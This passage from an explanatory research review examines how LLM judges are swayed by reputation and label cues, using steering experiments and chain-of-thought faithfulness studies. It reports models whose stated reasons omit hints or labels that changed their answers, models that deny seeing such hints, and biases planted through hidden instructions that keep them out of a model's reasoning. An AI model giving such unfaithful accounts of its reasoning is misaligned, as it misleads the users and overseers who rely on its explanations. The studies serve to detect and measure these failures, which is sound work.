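Activations ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Its training penalises the error in the rebuilt activations and the number of nonzero a's, so only a few directions are active for any token, and a person can often tell what each one responds to. These directions are the "features" that Xie and Al-Moubayed scored with SHAP. Raising or lowering one of the a's is the same as steering along its direction.

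### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model knows a name. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how often it was active at the end of a name:

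Separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction identified features that detect unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then steered the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player as a result. The results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

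These features concern recognition rather than reputation. For example, an admired novelist and a disgraced one could both activate the known-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals and factual answers, so their work does not show that a judge's score depends on these features.

### Seven cues added to the same answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, took 500 questions from each of nine standard test sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and had six models write the answers. Seven LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, first as written and then with a favourable or unfavourable version of seven cues.

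The table shows the average change for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same answers without a cue. Its average score without a cue was 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Authority | An academic reference | +0.02 | "[citation needed]" and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
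| Bandwagon | Most earlier reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most earlier reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Diversity | The author is an "LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 | The author is a "known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Refinement | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output" that no human has reviewed | −0.57 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer wording | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |

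"Authority" here means citations, not a person's standing. The cue closest to a personal reputation is "known extremist". The prestige, bandwagon, diversity and refinement cues work as label swaps because they leave the answer unchanged.

For all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. However, comparison with the no-cue baseline exaggerates some effects. Even a note that reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama's score, so part of the bandwagon penalty may come from having any such note. Comparing the two bandwagon notes with each other gives an effect of 1.10 points instead of 1.56. The same comparison for prestige, "GPT-4:" against "GPT-2:", gives 0.39.

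Xu and colleagues call these changes bias, and support this with a check on people. Three graduate students compared answers with and without the bandwagon, authority, diversity and refinement cues, and rated the two versions as equally good. But the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answers were the same. A judge that sees only one version can't make this comparison, so it has more reason to take the cue into account. The prompts printed in the paper also have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges didn't receive the question, they had little to judge by besides the answer and the cue.

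### How the researchers found the directions

For the internal analysis, Xu and colleagues used three open models and reported most results for Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token before the score. They then selected the pairs in which a cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and calculated the change in activations for each pair.

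They estimated each cue's direction in six ways. Three methods summarised the changes, for example by averaging them, and the other three found the boundary that best separated ordinary inputs from strongly affected ones. Directions from methods of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.91 or higher (1 means identical), while those from methods of different types had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.65. Using one direction per cue is also a simplification, because at layer 25 the main direction accounted for 39 to 47 percent of the variation in the changes, and it took five directions to account for 83 to 89 percent.

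The activations contained clear traces of the cues even when the score didn't change. Given one input with an unfavourable cue and one without, a classifier could tell which was which 97 percent of the time. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder. Given one input whose score fell and one whose score didn't, a simple predictor based on the directions could tell which was which 82 percent of the time. This was measured on three test sets that the researchers had not used to find the directions. Finding a direction that detects a prestigious label is therefore weak evidence that the label affects the judgement.

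### Steering the judge up and down

To test whether the directions could change scores, the researchers added each one to Llama's activations while it judged answers without a cue. They repeated this with another cue's direction and with a random direction of the same size. The table shows how far the scores moved, measured as the average number of points each score would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.

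| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction moved the scores far more than a random direction did, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. It also moved them about twice as far as the cue itself did, because the researchers chose the strength that shifted scores the most. They considered only strengths at which at least 93 percent of the outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of the answers was preserved at least as well as with the cue in the text. The experiment shows what the direction can do at high strength, but not how much of the cue's ordinary effect passes through it. Xu and colleagues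 likewise claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, and that it may not be the route the judge normally uses.

The steering results also call for caution because they were strongest at layer 30 for authority and at layer 31, the last, for the other three cues, when the model has almost finished calculating its score. The directions also came from pairs in which the score had dropped sharply, so they may partly represent an upcoming low score rather than a poor source.

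Subtracting the directions from judgements that a cue had already distorted closed 62 percent of the gap to the original scores for authority, 61 percent for bandwagon and 52 percent for refinement. When the researchers estimated the directions on some inputs and tested them on others, the figures fell to 54, 51 and 45 percent. Having a language model rewrite the answer neutrally closed only 9 to 15 percent of the gap. But anyone who knows that a sentence about reviewers is causing the distortion can delete it, which restores the original input exactly.

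This correction also ran only on inputs whose scores had dropped by at least two points. A working system could not identify those inputs, and subtracting the direction on every input might raise the scores of answers that had no cue.

### Do prestige and authority share a mechanism with the other cues?

Authority partly shares a signal with the other cues, at least in Llama. Directions taken from the other cues moved the scores 0.71 points, which is 44 percent of the effect of authority's own direction and more than three times the effect of a random one. The directions would be interchangeable if all the cues worked through one common signal, and another cue's direction would do no better than a random one if the cues had nothing in common. The results for bandwagon, diversity and refinement also fall between these two extremes.

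The shared part could be a general distrust of the answer, or just the low score the judge is about to output. The figures for authority are also less comparable than the others. The 1.62 comes from a direction found with a classifier at layer 30, whereas the researchers say the swapped directions come from a different method at layer 31.

The question is still open for prestige. Xu and colleagues tested the five strongest unfavourable cues and the strongest favourable one, and prestige was too weak to be included. They report no steering along a prestige direction and no swap between prestige and another cue, so changes in scores are their only evidence that their broad conclusion about bias in LLM judges applies to prestige.

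### Endorsements from students and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested the effect of authority in the everyday sense, meaning the standing of the person who offers an opinion. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with an endorsement that gave no reasons, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". The endorser had one of four levels of expertise, and the endorsed answer was sometimes wrong.

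The clearest results came from the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 54.3 percent correctly without an endorsement.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Change in entropy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | +0.13 |
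| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.26 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so lower entropy means greater confidence. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model became less accurate and more confident. About 81 percent of its answers were then wrong, so most of the extra confidence probably went to wrong answers.

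Comparing one endorser with another is more reliable than comparing an endorsement with no endorsement. On MedQA, a first-year student's wrong suggestion raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B by 18 points. The suggestion is very unlikely to have taught the model any medicine, but the extra line may have made it clearer that the model should pick a letter. Accuracy was 24 points lower with a physician than with the student, and only the endorser's description had changed.

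Some deference to a physician is reasonable. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60 percent chance, B 20 percent, and C and D 10 percent each. A physician who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the other answers, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance of B rises to 75 percent, so the model should switch. If a student who is right 35 percent of the time picks B instead, A remains the best answer at 53 percent. Deferring more to endorsers with more expertise is therefore a bias only if the model overrates the endorser or underrates its own knowledge, and the experiment did not measure either.

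Mammen and colleagues also report that models built for reasoning were about as susceptible as the others. But they read each model's probabilities for the answer letters without having it write anything first, so the reasoning models had no chance to work through the question. Two of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 26 and 28 percent on MedQA without an endorsement, close to the score expected from guessing.

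### Steering away from the expert

Mammen and colleagues used writing style instead of job titles to find a direction for expertise. They took about 30 questions from each field and wrote correct answers in the style of people with different levels of expertise, without mentioning who was speaking. They then subtracted the average activations for the least expert style from those for the most expert style.

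When a physician endorsed a wrong answer on MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, subtracting this direction raised the models' accuracy toward its level without an endorsement. Adding it made endorsements from people with little expertise more persuasive. Steering tended to work best in the middle third of the layers, although the researchers did not test the layers systematically.

This design deals with the objection that the direction might only encode the words "board-certified physician". A direction that came from style and still weakened the response to a job title suggests that the model connects the two, but the connection may not be authority. In one pair of texts, the expert version describes CRISPR, a method of editing genes, as "derived from the bacterial immune system", while the novice version compares it to find-and-replace in Word. These texts differ in formality, precision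 and amount of information, as well as in apparent expertise. One example listed under medicine is about how neural networks store features.

Mammen and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random direction, which Xu and colleagues used to rule out a general disturbance. They also do not report whether the same steering weakened the effect of a physician's correct endorsements, from which DeepSeek-R1 gained 38 points. If steering removed this gain along with the harm from wrong endorsements, it would have made the model ignore physicians rather than judge their advice better.

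### What a prestige direction would have to show

A direction in the model's activations found by comparing prestigious labels with ordinary ones could reflect differences other than prestige. "Harvard University" and "an online college", for example, also differ in length, familiarity and country. A researcher could check for this by finding the direction using universities and testing it on newspapers or novelists, where the wording is different but prestige still varies. If the direction only worked for universities, it would probably not represent prestige in general.

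Removing the direction may also remove information that a judge needs for rating reliability. The researcher should therefore check afterwards that scores for an essay's merits depend less on the name and that answers to "Is this source reliable?" are as accurate as before. If accuracy also falls, the intervention has removed knowledge about sources, not just stopped the judge from misusing it.

### Reputations that the prompt does not state

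Most of the cues in these experiments state the source's standing explicitly, such as a note that reviewers disliked an answer or the label "board-certified physician". But the signature of Robert Hale, the disgraced columnist in the earlier example, affects an essay's score only if the judge recalls who he is.

Among the seven cues that Xu and colleagues used, prestige comes closest to this. The label "GPT-2:" doesn't state that the system is old and weak, so the judge has to recall that from its training. Prestige is also one of the two cues that they did not steer. Ferrando and colleagues studied knowledge recalled from training, but only whether the model had it. None of the three studies examines an unsigned text whose author the model recognises from the writing, even though current models can often recognise authors this way.

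Combining the methods would test this more directly. A researcher could give an open model the same essay under a famous byline and an unknown one, then strengthen the unknown-name feature only on the tokens of the famous name. If the score moved to the level of the unknown byline, the name would be affecting the judgement at least partly through recognition. Repeating this with admired and disgraced authors whom the model knows equally well would help separate recognition from reputation, because the same change should lower the score for the admired authors and raise it for the disgraced ones.

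## Whether the model's stated reasons mention the reputation

A model's *stated reasons* are the explanation it gives for a judgement, or the visible reasoning it writes beforehand. Anyone can ask for them, while few people can inspect the model's activations. If stated reasons reliably mentioned a reputation when it had affected the score, a tester could read them instead of running label swaps.

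Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons do not reliably reveal what influenced its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the cause.

### Reasoning models and the Stanford professor

Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models* to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39 percent.

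Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each without a hint and then with each of six hints that favoured a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed the wrong answer. The models switched to the professor's answer in 2,034 runs, about a third of the runs with this hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and judged whether it relied on the hint. By that standard, the models acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9 percent of the runs where they switched.

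A second method counted any phrase such as "the professor believes" as a mention and passed only the remaining cases to other models. It put the rate of mentions at 97.3 percent. The models therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but they often presented the answer as if they had worked it out themselves. A judge might similarly note that a paper is by a Nobel laureate and then attribute its high score entirely to the methods.

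Users who see only the final answer are less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a keyword search across all the hints, about 88 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for a single answer, which may have made many replies too short to discuss anything else.

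These rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 75 percent of the influential hints in Young's test, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. Asking a model directly about a hint is also unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints that had affected their answers.

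*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to examine an option more closely, and the arguments it then writes down might determine its answer. Such an explanation is incomplete rather than false, but it omits the professor's influence, which is what a test of reputation effects is meant to detect.

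### Comparing each concept's effect with how often the model cites it

Hint experiments check whether a model mentions one planted cue. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that covers all the main parts of a question:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the *concepts* in the question, such as two job applicants' ages. It notes the current value of each concept and suggests alternatives.
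2. The helper rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The change in its answers gives the concept's *causal effect*.
4. The helper reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer.

The causal effect is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With two possible answers, let p be the original probability of one answer and p′ its probability after the change:

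Causal effect = p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) × ln[(1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)]

A concept's causal effect is zero if changing its value leaves the probability the same. When a concept has several alternative values, the method averages their effects. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the Pearson correlation between the concepts' causal effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is 1 if the citation rate rises linearly with the effect, and negative if the model tends to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

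Suppose a model reads notes on a new novel and decides whether a magazine's book review should recommend it. It recommends the novel in 80 percent of runs. The four concepts and all the figures below are invented.

| Concept | Change | Recommended after the change | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | Coherent to full of holes | 50% | 0.22 | 90% |
| Prose | Vivid to flat | 60% | 0.10 | 70% |
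| Setting | Port to inland town | 80% | 0.00 | 40% |
| Author's fame | Famous to unknown | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |

The causal effect of fame is 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38. This is the largest of the four effects, yet no explanation mentions fame.

To find the correlation, subtract each column's average (0.175 for the effects and 0.5 for the citation rates) from its entries. Multiplying the two results in each row and adding the products gives 0.018 − 0.015 + 0.0175 − 0.1025 = −0.082. The squared differences add up to 0.0803 for the effects and 0.46 for the citation rates, so:

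Faithfulness = −0.082 ÷ √(0.0803 × 0.46) = −0.43

The omission of a single concept, fame, accounts for the poor score. The correlation would be 0.99 without the row for fame, and 0.95 if every explanation cited fame.

Such correlations are noisy because each question has only a few concepts. Matton and colleagues therefore estimated them with a statistical model that pools information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. One question in their study described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. The ordinary correlation for the question's three concepts is −0.5, and the pooled estimate is −0.34.

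GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers and only 2 percent of its explanations mentioned wealth. A model can therefore score well overall even if its explanations rarely mention the factor a tester cares about. A tester interested in an author's fame has to look at the results for fame specifically.

The models' explanations also left out factors unrelated to social bias. On one medical exam question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. Across 30 medical questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude, with wide margins of error.

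### Searching for influences that go unmentioned

The edited job, loan and university applications mentioned earlier come from an automated search that Arcuschin and colleagues built to find factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. They ran it on seven models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

For each type of application, the software grouped similar examples and gave 30 of them to a language model, which suggested attributes that might matter. This model did not see the tested models' answers. The software then dropped any attribute that a tested model cited in more than 30 percent of its ordinary responses. For each remaining attribute, it created pairs of applications that differed in that attribute and tested them in growing batches. It stopped early when the result was clear or a significant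 effect was very unlikely, which saved about a third of the work.

An attribute counted as an *unverbalised bias* if it changed decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs with different decisions. Another language model checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute. Dismissing an applicant's religion as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it in a summary did not. On 100 examples, the checker agreed with human labels 84 percent of the time.

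The search recovered effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand in the hiring data. All the unverbalised effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minority groups. The search also found new effects. QwQ-32B invited applicants to interview 4 percentage points more often when they had better Spanish, though the job description listed no language requirement. Both Gemma models approved loans 3.3 to 4.8 points more often when the applicant was proficient in English or wrote formally.

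A model's explanations can each sound reasonable and still hide a pattern across cases. Given two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

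Arcuschin and colleagues checked the search by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through hidden instructions. In 40 cases the model had to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the search found 34 of these biases. In another 40 the model had to state the bias openly, and the search correctly excluded them all.

Because of the 30 percent limit, the search can miss partial omissions. If the reasoning cites an attribute in 40 percent of the pairs with different decisions, the search excludes that attribute from the results, even though the reasoning omits it in the other 60 percent.

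The same method could test the effect of an author's reputation. The model would read essays with bylines and decide whether a magazine should publish each one. Since the pipeline accepts attributes proposed by people, a tester could add "the author is famous" and "the author has invented quotations". The pipeline would then put contrasting bylines on each essay, count how many decisions changed and check whether the reasoning cited the author. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a numerical measure could replace the yes-or-no decision.

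The citation check would need the most work because it misses indirect references. For example, praise for "an assured, seasoned voice" may refer to the prose or to the writer's career.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. Arcuschin and colleagues describe related work by Lai and colleagues, who started from known biases, including a bias towards authority, and had a language model write them into the responses that a judge evaluates.

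### Omitted influences and empty mentions

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published evidence on source reputation. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a short reason for each choice. Each text carried a label, such as one attributing it to a human expert, and the researchers then swapped the two labels.

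| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift towards the first label | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert / unknown source | Factual answers | 18 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human / language model | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated / uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | From 2025 / from 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black / white author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
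| Qwen3-235B | Black / white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The second row is a clear case of omission. A shift of 45 points means that Gemma changed its choice for at least 45 of the 100 pairs when the labels swapped, but only three of its 200 explanations mentioned a label. For at least 42 of the changed choices, then, neither explanation mentioned one. The percentages for mentions cover all explanations, not just those for changed choices, so a low percentage is weaker evidence of omission when the shift is small.

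The last two rows show the opposite failure, where the explanation mentions an attribute that has no visible effect on the choice. A judge might write "as one would expect from this celebrated author" and give the same score as it would without the name. In the invented book review, citing fame in 90 percent of explanations when its effect was zero would give a correlation of 0.49. Moëll's model made a similar mistake about the text itself when it praised vocabulary that hardly affected its scores.

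However, the shift is an average, so opposite effects on different answers may have cancelled out, as they did in Popov's filename experiment. Counting the individual choices that changed would help show whether this happened.

A model can also mention an attribute only to dismiss it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' likely ethnicity, once calling it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". That might be true of the model's decision, but the only way to confirm it is to change the attribute and see whether the decision changes.

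Marioriyad and colleagues tested older models that stated their choice before the reason. The keywords that accompanied the news-outlet ratings also came after the choice. Current models that reason first might mention labels more often. But in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unverbalised biases as a comparable model without reasoning training.

### What explanations can still tell a tester

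An unreliable explanation can still carry information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its next. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five models, including some of the same eighteen, then predicted how each of the eighteen would answer a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation provided:

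Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer helped less, which suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

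A model's explanations are a good source of hypotheses for a tester. If several explanations mention that an author once resigned in disgrace, the tester should remove or change that detail and measure the effect on the model's judgement. The tester should do the same even if none mentions it, because a detail can influence the judgement without appearing in the explanations.

Explanations can also show that a model recognised a text's author. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek R1 wrote "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately" about an unsigned essay. But searching the reasoning for keywords can produce false positives. Moëll's automatic check flagged texts as recognised when the reasoning contained words such as "Nobel", even if the model named no author.

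When a prompt states a cue openly, a model can not only explain its answer but also consult a copy of itself that never sees the cue. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a tool for calling such a copy with selected details removed, so that its answer could not depend on them. But when told to ignore race and gender, the models used the tool in only 24 to 30 percent of cases, so a tester would do better to make the blinded call directly. Even the blinded copy may recognise a famous author's writing.
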